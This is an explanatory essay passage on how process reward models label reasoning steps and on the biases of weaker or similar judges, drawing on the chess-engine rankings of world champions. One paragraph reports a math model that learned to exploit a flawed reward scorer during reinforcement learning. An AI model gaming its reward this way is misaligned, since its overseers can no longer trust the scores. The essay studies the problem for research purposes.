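*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) provides more direct evidence that the best move depends on who plays next. It used collaborative versions of chess that pair a powerful engine with a much weaker one. Engines designed to find near-optimal moves were inadequate partners. Agents built for the partnership outperformed a leading engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess.

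### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

Researchers who label reasoning steps automatically also have to choose a completer, and they usually choose a convenient language model. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* describes the method used in an early example, Math-Shepherd (2024). The completer writes K different endings from the step in question, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key. The step's label is either soft (the share of right answers) or hard (1 if any answer is right). Researchers call these Monte Carlo labels, after the general name for estimates based on random sampling.

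Let q be the completer's chance of success from the step. The soft label is then q on average, and the probability that the hard label comes out as 1 is

1 − (1 − q)^K

| Completer's chance of success | Hard label is 1, with 8 samples | With 16 samples | With 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.6% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

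If the completer repairs a wrong step 10% of the time, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight samples succeeds and the hard label counts the step as correct. Each additional sample raises the chance of this error.

A sound step can also be marked wrong if the problem is too hard for the completer. If the completer can finish the problem from that step only 5% of the time, all eight samples fail with a probability of 66%, and the step counts as wrong. The wrong step in the first problem is therefore more likely to pass than this sound one. The soft labels have the same defect, since they average 0.10 for the wrong step and 0.05 for the sound one.

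A 10% repair rate is plausible. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found reasoning errors in 107 solutions, 24 of which (22%) still reached the right answer. If a completer had a 22% chance of success after every wrong step, the hard label from eight samples would pass 87% of the wrong steps. The real share would be lower because the chance of recovery varies, with some errors harmless and others fatal.

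*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) found that steps labeled correct are typically unreliable when only a few of their continuations succeed. Those successes tend to be incidental, for instance because the model corrects itself later, and in training these steps act like wrong steps mislabeled as correct.

Monte Carlo labels also inherit any mistakes in the answer key. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of their physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. When a completer solves such a problem correctly, its answer doesn't match the key, so every sound step looks wrong.

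### How wrong the labels are

*SCAN* checked Monte Carlo labels against 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. A model wrote eight endings from each step, and the first step with no successful ending was labelled the first error. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the endings, 56.2% of the labels were wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, 51.8% were wrong.

Whether labels placed the error too early or too late depended on how often the completer could solve the problem. Labels that were too early came mostly from problems it could rarely solve. Labels that were too late were spread more evenly for Llama, but for the stronger Qwen model they came mostly from problems it usually solved, where it could recover from a bad step.

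*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* found that hard labels agreed with human judgements of single steps 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the completer. A larger completer did not guarantee better agreement. Labels from a mathematical model with 1.5 billion parameters matched human judgements on 65.5% of steps, while those from a general model with 32 billion matched on 63.1%.

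### Repairing the labels

*SCAN* keeps only the problems that the completer solves reliably. It also softens the labels just before the apparent first error and divides the completer's success rate after the step by its success rate from the bare problem, capping the result at 1. If a completer solves a problem 50% of the time from scratch and 40% after a certain step, the step's label is 0.8. Like measuring progress, this partly cancels out the completer's general strength, but it uses division and always compares against the success rate from the bare problem.

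The share of wrong labels fell to 19.1% for Llama and 29.4% for Qwen, though part of the improvement presumably comes from dropping the problems on which the completers do worst. The correction still can't detect an error that doesn't lower the solver's chance of success. In the algebra solution, the false step 2 left that chance at 0.40, where it started, so the step's corrected label would be a perfect 1.

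A scorer trained on these labels reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, the test of finding first errors. The paper's headline improvement is measured from 19.9, the score of an untrained Qwen model prompted to judge solutions, so it includes everything the training taught. A cleaner comparison combined Monte Carlo labels with a second model's judgements, using 100,000 samples each time. Adding *SCAN*'s corrections raised the F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

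The *SCAN* scorer also has a weakness that the average doesn't show. On Omni-MATH, one of the benchmark's two olympiad-level sets, it practically ties with a scorer trained on human labels, with F1 scores of 44.2 and 44.3. But it accepts only 53.1% of the sound solutions there, compared with 86.3% for the other scorer, and makes up for this by locating more of the errors. On OlympiadBench, the other olympiad-level set, its F1 is lower, at 45.9 against 50.7.

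The noise-aware method instead has another language model read each successful ending and discard it as evidence if the completer explicitly corrected the step in question. This raised agreement with human labels to between 67% and 71%. The researchers then train a scorer, replace any label that differs sharply from the scorer's output with that output, and train again. ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after the second.

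In one solution, a model correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The scorer trained on plain labels gave this step 40.3 out of 100, and the final scorer gave it 89.1. In another solution, a model treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The first scorer gave that step 88.9, and the final one gave it 35.8.

The second correction relies on the researchers' debatable claim that, once they have removed the self-corrected endings, a sharp disagreement more likely means a bad label than a bad scorer. But the labels made this way still disagreed with people on about 31% of steps. The method clearly worked on this benchmark, but it could also entrench the scorer's confident mistakes.

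The contrastive method scores a step without completing the solution. It measures how much the step raises the model's log-probability of the right answer, then subtracts the average rise for several plausible wrong answers. Suppose a step raises the right answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers a single wrong answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.1. The score is ln 4 + ln 2, or about 2.1. A step that makes both answers twice as likely scores zero.

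Labelling this way took 16% as long as Monte Carlo sampling and generated 2% as much text. The resulting scorer had an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for plain Monte Carlo labels and 36.6 for progress labels in the style of Setlur and colleagues. A hybrid that used some Monte Carlo sampling early in each solution reached 36.8 and took 30% as long as full Monte Carlo sampling. The method still depends on a completer, because the probabilities come from a particular model, which has to answer immediately after the step instead of reasoning to the end.

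These F1 scores are comparable only within each paper, because the models and data differ between papers. Plain Monte Carlo labels alone produced 27.7 here, 30.4 in the noise-aware study and 40.1 in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

A step's correctness, unlike its value, can be judged without assuming who will finish the solution, provided that something can check the step directly. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes its step scores from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Each command in a proof earns a reward for its own validity, whatever happens later. The training method then subtracts the model's average success on the problem from that reward, so it penalizes an invalid command more on an easy problem than on a hard one. The model's ability therefore affects how strongly training reinforces or discourages a step, but not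 whether the step counts as valid.

### When a predicted value is too high

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines the success probability of a partial solution as the chance that a specified language model will reach the right answer from there. By this standard, leading process reward models often overestimate success. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald report the same problem in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026).

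Part of the cause may be that the scorer was trained on one model's completions and then applied to another's. Suppose a strong model succeeds from a certain step 80% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A scorer that had perfectly learned labels from the strong model would give the step 0.8, which far overestimates the weak model's chances.

Inflated scores do no harm in best-of-N selection as long as the better answers still score higher, but they make a program stop too soon when a developer uses them to decide how many attempts a problem needs. Ma and colleagues adjust the scores with a statistical method that also produces confidence bounds. The adjustment substantially improved the predictions of scorers that already ranked solutions reliably.

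*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) measures overestimation separately. The usual Brier score averages the squared gaps between predicted and observed success rates, so it penalizes predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 equally when the observed rate is 0.5. A second version counts only overestimates, such as the 0.8.

### Choosing a completer that helps

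Setlur and colleagues treat the choice of who completes the solution as a design decision. They measure progress with a separate completer, which they call a prover, and they call a scorer that predicts this progress a process advantage verifier. Neither the model in training nor a completer that succeeds from almost any partial solution makes a useful prover.

Setlur and colleagues state two conditions on the completer. Its progress scores must differ enough between the steps that the model in training is likely to take. In the notation of the previous section, with π for that model and μ for the completer, the variance of A^μ(s, a) over steps a chosen by π should be large. The completer's scores must also not conflict too strongly with the model's own, so the average of A^μ(s, a) × A^π(s, a) should not be very negative. A step that sets up an integral might help a completer that can do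 calculus but lead a model that can't into a dead end. Setlur and colleagues prove that, if all the values are known exactly, the guaranteed improvement from a small training update grows with the variance and shrinks with the conflict between the scores.

A simple way to make a stronger completer is to let the model try K times and keep the best answer. If the selection never misses a right answer, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − q)^K, the same formula as for the hard label. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time after step A and 30% of the time after step B:

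| Completer | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 completer separates the steps most clearly, while best-of-32 hardly separates them. In experiments, when Setlur and colleagues used progress scores to guide the search of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, best-of-4 also beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32.

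A completer can be weaker than the model it helps. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion version was a better completer than the 27-billion model. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion model was the best completer for both itself and the 9-billion model, though the models in training overtook it within a few updates. A chess analyst would normally want the strongest engine available to get an accurate verdict on the move. A completer is used to improve the model, and accurate values don't help with that if they are the same for every step.

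Finding a suitable completer can be difficult. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested progress rewards on a puzzle in which a model must find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. Their small Qwen model never solved the version with ten branches of ten points each. They tried completers based on two models that solved about 65% and 85% of these puzzles. The completers gave non-zero progress scores to about 50% and 60% of steps, but the trained model still solved nothing and often ended up repeating characters or words. Their implementation, which they wrote themselves because no official code was available, did work on a smaller puzzle that the model already solved about 20% of the time.

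Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the completers were too poorly aligned with the model. The completers may also have been too strong, since the experiment used the best of four attempts, which could have brought their success rates close to 100%. The alignment condition would not have revealed either problem. A model that never succeeds has a measured progress of zero on every step, so the average product of its progress and the completer's is zero for any completer. Adding easier puzzles with five branches of five points to the training data allowed the model to learn the harder ones from outcome scores alone.

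## Whether the judge must be stronger than the judged

A completer can be weaker than the model it helps, but a judge weaker than the model it grades may mark good decisions as mistakes. Chess players argued about this problem in 2006, after two computer scientists ranked the world champions with an engine that many of them would have beaten.

### Ranking the champions with Crafty

In *Computers choose*, Guid and Bratko (2006) used the open-source engine Crafty to evaluate more than 37,000 positions from the world championship matches of 1886 to 2006. The matches covered fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. The main measure was each champion's average centipawn loss according to Crafty, expressed in pawns.

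*Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (Guid, 2010) describes how Crafty searched every position to a fixed depth of 12 half-moves. The fixed depth gave complicated positions more computing time and let anyone repeat the analysis on another machine. The analysis left out the openings, because recent champions know far more opening theory than earlier ones. It also left out positions where both the best move and the played move were worth more than two pawns to one side. A player who is winning easily often prefers a safe move to the best one, and Guid didn't want to count that as an error. The computation took 36 computers more than ten days.

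| Champion | Average loss in pawns | Rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 1 |
| Kramnik | 0.107 | 2 |
| Karpov | 0.127 | 3 |
| Kasparov | 0.130 | 4 |
| Fischer | 0.154 | 11 |
| Euwe | 0.173 | 13 |
| Steinitz | 0.226 | 14 |

Capablanca's first place surprised many readers, though he preferred simple positions, where errors are rarer. The more serious complaint was that Crafty's rating was only about 2620. Guid and Bratko argued that its evaluations only had to be accurate on average, because small occasional errors would cancel out. That is true of random errors, but if Crafty regularly undervalued one style of play, adding more positions would not help.

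### Riis's objection

Riis replied that the study measured which champion played most like Crafty. He pointed out that if Crafty graded its own games at the same search depth, its average loss would be zero, and it would finish above every champion and every stronger engine. He also expected, though he gave no data, that engines stronger than Crafty would rank roughly in reverse order of strength, because the better an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty.

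Riis found two famous moves that Crafty misjudged at a depth of 12. Against Bent Larsen at Portorož, Fischer captured on h5 with his rook. Crafty rated a bishop capture on g7 higher and counted Fischer's move as an error of 0.41 pawns, although only the rook capture led to a clear win. Against Nigel Short in Zurich in 2001, Kasparov moved a bishop to h6, which was crushing and may have been the only winning move. Crafty counted it as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among its top 20 moves. Riis also found a few moves by Capablanca that Crafty scored too low, but none that it misjudged so badly.

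Neither game came from a title match, so these moves did not affect the ranking, and two examples can't show how common such misjudgements are. But a few could matter for a champion with a small sample. Fischer, who had only about 600 positions in the study, scored worse than Karpov. Crafty would have had to overstate Fischer's errors by 16 pawns in total to account for the whole difference. Eight misjudged moves like Kasparov's bishop move would be enough, or 39 like the rook capture. The same 16 pawns would have changed Karpov's score by only about 0.003, because he had more than 5,000 positions.

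Riis doubted that a stronger engine would solve the problem, because it would still favour safe players over attackers such as Mikhail Tal. His objection concerns who plays the remaining moves, so even a perfect judge wouldn't resolve it.

### The credit formula

Guid and Bratko answered with a small probability model, which appeared alongside Riis's review. It has five premises:

1. Every position has one best move and n inferior ones. In their example, n is 10.
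2. A player finds the best move with probability p, and the judge finds it with probability pc.
3. Anyone who misses the best move is equally likely to choose any of the inferior ones.
4. The judge credits the player whenever the player's move matches the judge's own choice.
5. The player's mistakes are statistically independent of the judge's.

The player can then earn credit in two ways. Either both find the best move, or both miss it and happen to choose the same inferior move. The judge's estimate of the player's success rate, p', is the sum of the two probabilities:

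p' = p·pc + (1 − p)(1 − pc)/n

Their example has three players, who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a judge who finds it 70% of the time. The other two judges in the table are added for comparison.

| Player's true rate | Credit from a perfect judge | Credit from a judge right 70% of the time | Credit from a judge right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 63.3% | 18.8% |
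| 80% | 80% | 56.6% | 17.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 49.9% | 16.4% |

The 70% judge's estimates are all far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the weakest player gains nothing from being exactly as strong as the judge. Guid shows that the ranking stays correct as long as the judge's success rate, pc, is greater than 1/(n + 1), the success rate of a judge choosing at random. With 11 moves to choose from, that is about 9%.

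He adds that a weak judge is more likely to rank players in the wrong order when the sample is small. The perfect judge separates the top two players by 10 percentage points, the 70% judge by 6.7 and the 20% judge by 1.2. For that gap to be twice its standard error, each player would need about 100 scored moves with the perfect judge, 430 with the 70% judge and 8,300 with the 20% judge.

Some of the premises are unrealistic but don't change the conclusion. Players don't spread their mistakes evenly over ten bad moves, because some bad moves are more tempting than others. If only two were tempting, the 70% judge would give credits of 64.5%, 59.0% and 53.5%, and the order would still be right. The real study also counted the size of each mistake, which the model ignores. The argument does depend on independence, the premise that Riis disputed.

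### When the judge and the player make the same mistakes

If the 70% player and the 70% judge make independent mistakes, both miss the best move in 9% of positions and choose the same wrong move in 0.9%. If their mistakes are correlated, perhaps because both overvalue the same kind of attack, they could both miss the best move in 12% of positions and choose the same wrong move in all of them.

| | Judge finds the best move | Judge misses it |
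|---|---|---|
| Player finds the best move | 52% | 18% |
| Player misses it | 18% | 12%, with the same wrong move |

The judge now credits this player with 52% + 12% = 64%. The 90% player, whose mistakes are still independent of the judge's, gets 63.3% and drops to second place, behind a player who errs three times as often.

A more general formula shows why so little overlap is enough. Let b be the share of positions where both are wrong, and s the share where they choose the same wrong move. Then

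p' = p + pc − 1 + b + s

With independent mistakes, this reduces to the original formula. A shared mistake raises the credit in two ways. The player gets credit for a wrong move, and the judge has one fewer mistake that might have denied the player credit for a right one. If all the mistakes are shared, b and s are both 30% and the player gets 100%, as in Riis's case of Crafty grading itself.

Shared mistakes don't always spoil a ranking, though. Suppose the judge repeats 40% of each player's mistakes, so it shares a mistake with the weaker player in 12% of positions and with the stronger one in 4%. Their credits are then 64% and 68%, which is the right order. The earlier ranking failed because the judge repeated a larger share of one player's mistakes than of the other's. When the shares are equal, the order reverses only if the judge repeats more than half of each player's mistakes. At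 60%, for example, the weaker player gets 76% and the stronger one 72%.

In the example with 12% overlap, the correlation between the player's mistakes and the judge's is 0.14, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. A fairly weak resemblance can therefore reverse the effect of a large difference in skill, if the player and the judge choose the same wrong moves.

### Other depths and stronger engines

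Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) examined whether the ranking of the champions would change with a stronger engine, a deeper search or more positions. They compared Crafty's rankings at every depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. The scores changed with depth, but champions with clearly different scores kept their order, even at depths of 2 and 3. Across 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth. According to Guid, the scores differed reliably for 48 of the 91 pairs of champions, so the order of the other 43 pairs remains uncertain.

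These tests do more to rule out chance than to answer Riis's objection. Crafty uses the same evaluation rules at every depth, so any bias towards quiet play in those rules would be present at every depth. Guid did look for a bias towards particular champions, but he treated Crafty's own scores at depth 12 as correct, so his test would not have detected a bias common to all depths.

A better test is to compare rankings from different engines. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2011) reported results from Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, all stronger than Crafty. The analysis used at least 1,000 positions each from Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions. Every engine at every depth ranked Capablanca first, the other champions as a group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last.

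Guid and Bratko also repeated the full ranking with Rybka 3. At almost all depths, Capablanca and Kramnik still led, with Kasparov and Karpov behind them and Euwe and Steinitz well below. But Rybka 3 placed Kasparov above Karpov, reversing the order Crafty had given at every depth. Fischer's result also improved significantly. They concluded that an engine's style may affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

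Riis therefore seems to have been wrong about the large differences and partly right about the small ones. Fischer and Kasparov, the champions whose moves he chose as examples, both did better when the stronger engine judged them. This is weak evidence for Kasparov, because his score had never differed reliably from Karpov's.

Before the Rybka results appeared, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta objected in *Chess Performance Benchmarking* that the order changed with search depth, so there was no reason to treat the depth-12 order as definitive. They accepted that the top and bottom of the order seemed established. Larger studies followed, but they changed the sample as well as the engine. Charles Sullivan analysed 617,446 positions from the champions' whole careers and got a somewhat different order. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes Jean-Marc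 Alliot's analysis of over two million positions, which he used to predict results between players of different eras, such as a 57:43 win for Carlsen over Vasily Smyslov.

### Scores that belong to one engine

A ranking can stay the same even when a change of engine changes the scores. Guid and Bratko give the example of a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca. After White's 12th move, ten engine versions searching to the same nominal depth gave the position values from −0.35 to +0.20. Two versions of Deep Shredder differed by 0.35. The champions' average losses also depended on the engine. Shredder's figures were close to Crafty's, while those of the two Rybkas differed considerably.

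Kasparov's average loss of 0.130 measures his disagreement with Crafty, and part of that disagreement came from Crafty's errors. Regan and colleagues point out that when a player chooses correctly and the engine doesn't, the engine's error counts as the player's. Some readers wrongly took the figure to mean that Kasparov gave away a pawn every eight moves.

They also measured how often players chose an engine's top-ranked move. In 104 positions from a 2007 tournament, one player matched Hiarcs 10 in 71% of cases and Rybka 2.3.2a in 88%. The opponents matched Hiarcs in 57% and Rybka in 45%, so the player's lead was 14 percentage points with Hiarcs and 43 with Rybka. Regan and colleagues recommend using a panel of engines, partly because a developer may have trained an engine on the games of a champion it later grades. A close match with one engine is evidence for an investigator who suspects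 that the player got help from it, but it biases a ranking of skill.

Regan had hoped to find a conversion factor for each engine, so that one set of equations would work for all of them and he could pool their values. *Sliding-Scale Problems* explains why this failed. Developers can reshape the numbers an engine reports without changing its play, as long as the moves keep their order. Engines also evaluate particular positions differently, and a conversion factor can't correct for that. He therefore refits his model for each major new engine release, which takes a quarter of a million processor-core hours per set of training data. Developers who replace one process reward model with another should expect a smaller version of the same problem. A score of 0.7 from the new model may not mean the same thing as 0.7 from the old one, even if both models rank solutions equally well.

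### Language models that share mistakes

AI researchers often use one language model to grade another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a setting very close to Guid and Bratko's model. They used a judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key and gave other models credit for matching them.

One of their data sets had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a second data set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures. Some of this agreement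 probably arises because certain wrong options are more plausible, but the judge rewards a shared mistake whatever its cause.

The general credit formula shows how this affects a comparison between two models. In an example where every figure is invented except the 60% agreement, the judge is right 80% of the time. The weaker model is right 70% of the time. It and the judge are both wrong on 15% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 9%, so it gets credit for 74%. The stronger model is right 90% of the time. It and the judge are both wrong on 8% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 4.8%, so it gets credit for 82.8%. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 20 points to about 9.

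Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. They underrated more accurate models, giving them no credit for right answers to questions the judge got wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge rated the weaker of two models higher. Judges marked written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the right answers were known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

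To measure how similar two models are, Goel and colleagues start from error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time, because both would be right on 81% of the questions and wrong on 1%. If they actually agree 91% of the time, k is 0.5. The researchers' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

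Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. Some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking because earlier studies found that judges favour their own outputs, but this is not enough if the judge also favours other models that make similar mistakes.

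The same study compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. More recently, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of pairs of judges in a group of ten. The dependence was stronger among highly accurate frontier models, including those from different companies. The chess ranking reversed at a correlation of 0.14, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 0.21 is between judges, not between a judge and the model it grades. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

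Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are therefore worth about three and a half independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes on tasks that test how sentences follow from one another. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and giving the more accurate judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost benefit.

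Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model. The overlap could come from shared training, unstated conventions in the human ratings, or disagreement among the raters. The study counted departures from those ratings as errors, so a label that every judge rejects may itself be wrong.

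### Where a weaker judge is enough

A weak judge can do more with written reasoning than the chess comparison suggests, because a reasoning step can be much easier to check than to find. Crafty had to find a strong move itself before it could recognise Kasparov's, but someone who can't factor 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to confirm a solution's factors. The credit formula doesn't apply to such a step, because the judge doesn't need to produce the answer. It becomes relevant again when checking means redoing the work, as with a claim that no shorter route exists.

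Some problems even allow an exact judge. Chess has tablebases, which store the results of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, created something similar for reasoning with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or the Tower of Hanoi. A program finds an optimal plan and uses it to score each possible step:

| Kind of step | Score |
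|---|---|
| Impossible in the current situation | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Forces a return to an earlier situation | 0.5 |
| Allowed, but not part of an optimal plan | 0.75 |
| Part of an optimal plan | 1 |

This produced about a million scored steps from almost 15,000 puzzles. Adding them to common training sets substantially improved process reward models, in mathematics and elsewhere. The optimal plans average only about eight steps, so the results are weak evidence about chains of 150 steps. Pisano and Navigli also point out that human labels are not exact. Lightman and colleagues selected annotators who agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

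Smaller models can also teach larger ones. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion that had already specialised in the task. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their teachers' 79.2%. The gains were larger when the teacher and the student made different mistakes. The teachers were smaller but initially more accurate at these tasks, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn from a teacher that is worse at everything.

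A weak judge can be good enough for ranking models if it beats chance, grades many decisions and resembles all the candidates about equally. It is a poor choice for comparing a model from its own family with one from another, or two models whose true difference is small. It also can't reward the best model for answers beyond its own ability. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes judges share. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating every pair of judge and model. With enough trusted examples, researchers could measure b and s directly instead of assuming independence.

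### Right rankings with wrong step scores

A judge can rank players correctly and still be wrong about most of the moves it marks as mistakes. In Guid and Bratko's example, a judge that finds the best move in 70% of positions scores a player who finds it in 90%. The judge marks the player's move as a mistake in 36.7% of positions. In 27% of all positions, the player has found the best move and the judge has not, so about 74% of the supposed mistakes are the best moves, and a coach who relied on this judge would wrongly correct them.

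The ranking is correct because the judge's errors lower everyone's average in a predictable way. Scoring a single step involves no averaging, so a scorer's ability to find errors has to be tested separately, for example with ProcessBench. That benchmark was published in 2025, so its solutions come from models much weaker than today's. A scorer that finds their errors might still miss those of a current model.

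*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* shows that finding errors and choosing answers are only loosely connected. The researchers trained a scorer without human step labels or an answer key. They inserted the labels "correct" and "wrong" after the steps of several solutions and measured the probability a language model assigned to each arrangement. They then trained the scorer to place the first error where the language model rated it most likely.

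The scorer's F1 scores on ProcessBench ranged from 58.3 on grade-school problems to 39.8 on the harder of the two olympiad-level sets. They averaged about 48, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately and 78.3 for the best model in Nikulkov's comparison. Yet when the scorer chose among eight answers to each problem, it got 60.1% of the problems right on average across three benchmarks. Nine scorers trained with human labels or answer keys got between 60.0% and 60.8%, and a perfect selector would have got 69.1%.

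One of the nine, a scorer that the researchers had trained on the same solutions with human labels, got 60.0% in selection, practically the same as the unsupervised scorer, but the two differed in reinforcement learning. The researchers used each as the only source of reward for a 7-billion-parameter math model. With the human-labelled scorer, training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations because the model learned to exploit the scorer's flaws. With the unsupervised scorer, training finished without any sign of this, though a general model of the same size eventually exploited both scorers.

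When a scorer chooses among eight finished answers, only its errors on those eight can affect the choice. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and rewards any mistake the scorer misses. Even if the model's mistakes are independent of the scorer's at the start, training tends to make them overlap.

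## Adjusting for how hard the decision was

Even perfect evaluations of each decision wouldn't show how hard it was. Two players can both lose 20 centipawns per move and differ widely in skill because one faced much harder positions. Lichess warns its users that Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how difficult it was to find.

The site therefore advises against treating accuracy like a test grade. Accuracy tends to fall in complex positions and rise in lopsided ones, where most moves barely change Win%. An opponent who blunders early makes the rest of the game easier, so an accuracy of 96% is weak evidence of cheating. Weaker players often resign later, and the long won endings that follow can raise accuracy further. Stronger players put each other under more pressure, which provokes mistakes on both sides. Accuracy rises only loosely with rating.

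Capablanca's first place in the Crafty ranking has the same weakness, since his low average loss partly reflects his preference for simple positions. Steering a game towards such positions is arguably a skill too, but a different one from finding good moves in hard positions.

### A model of fallible players

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) estimates how often a player of a given strength will choose each legal move in a position. The Crafty study had used only the played move and the engine's top move. This paper also uses the values of the other legal moves, because players find the best move more easily when it is clearly better than the rest. If five moves are about equally good and the others are much worse, each of the five should have around a 20% chance of being played.

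The model has four steps:

1. The engine gives every legal move a value. Regan and Haworth used Rybka 3 at a search depth of 13 half-moves and evaluated up to 50 moves per position.
2. A logarithmic scale converts each move's shortfall from the best move into a scaled loss, δ. A small change in value counts for less the further the position is from level: the model divides it by 1 + x, where x is either side's advantage in pawns. A fall from 0 to −1 then costs ln 2, or 0.69. A fall from −1 to −3 also costs 0.69, although it is twice as large in pawns.
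3. Each move gets a weight, y = exp(−(δ/s)^c). The best move has a weight of 1. The parameter s, called sensitivity, describes how well the player notices small differences, and lower is better. The parameter c, called consistency, describes how reliably the player avoids clearly bad moves, and higher is better.
4. The weights become probabilities through pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. The model sets p₀ so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

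The scale in step 2 came from more than 150,000 games. Players' average losses in pawns varied with the size of the advantage, and the logarithm evened out this variation in every kind of event that Regan and Haworth examined.

Most models of choice make the probability of an inferior option a multiple of the best option's probability, whereas step 4 makes it a power of that probability. In *London Calling* (2018), Regan compared the two methods on 10,289 positions from a tournament held in London in 1883. When he fitted the ordinary model to the players' rate of agreement with the engine, 47.3%, it predicted an average loss of 0.145 pawns, but the actual average was 0.270. A second parameter corrected the average loss, but the model then underestimated how often players chose the second-best move, predicting 10.9% when the actual rate was 16.9%. The power model predicted a rate of 17.4%.

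To link the parameters to ratings, Regan and Haworth collected games in which both players were rated within about 10 points of a round number such as 2700 or 2600. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They then chose the s and c that best reproduced how often the players chose the best move, the second-best and so on. The table gives some results for 2006 to 2009, with the model's predictions in brackets.

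| Rating | s | c | Agreement with the engine | Average scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% (56.2%) | 0.056 (0.056) |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% (52.3%) | 0.074 (0.072) |
| 2000 | 0.143 | 0.464 | 46.1% (46.9%) | 0.115 (0.110) |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% (44.0%) | 0.137 (0.133) |

The relationship is close but not perfectly smooth, since players rated 1800 lost slightly less per move than players rated 1900. It has also been stable over time. The sensitivity of 2600-rated players was 0.087 in 1976–1979 and 0.089 in 2006–2009, so there is little sign that the same rating now stands for weaker play. Regan later reversed this procedure to rate whole matches, finding the s and c that fit a set of moves and looking up the matching rating. He got the wide range for Fischer and Spassky in 1972 this way.

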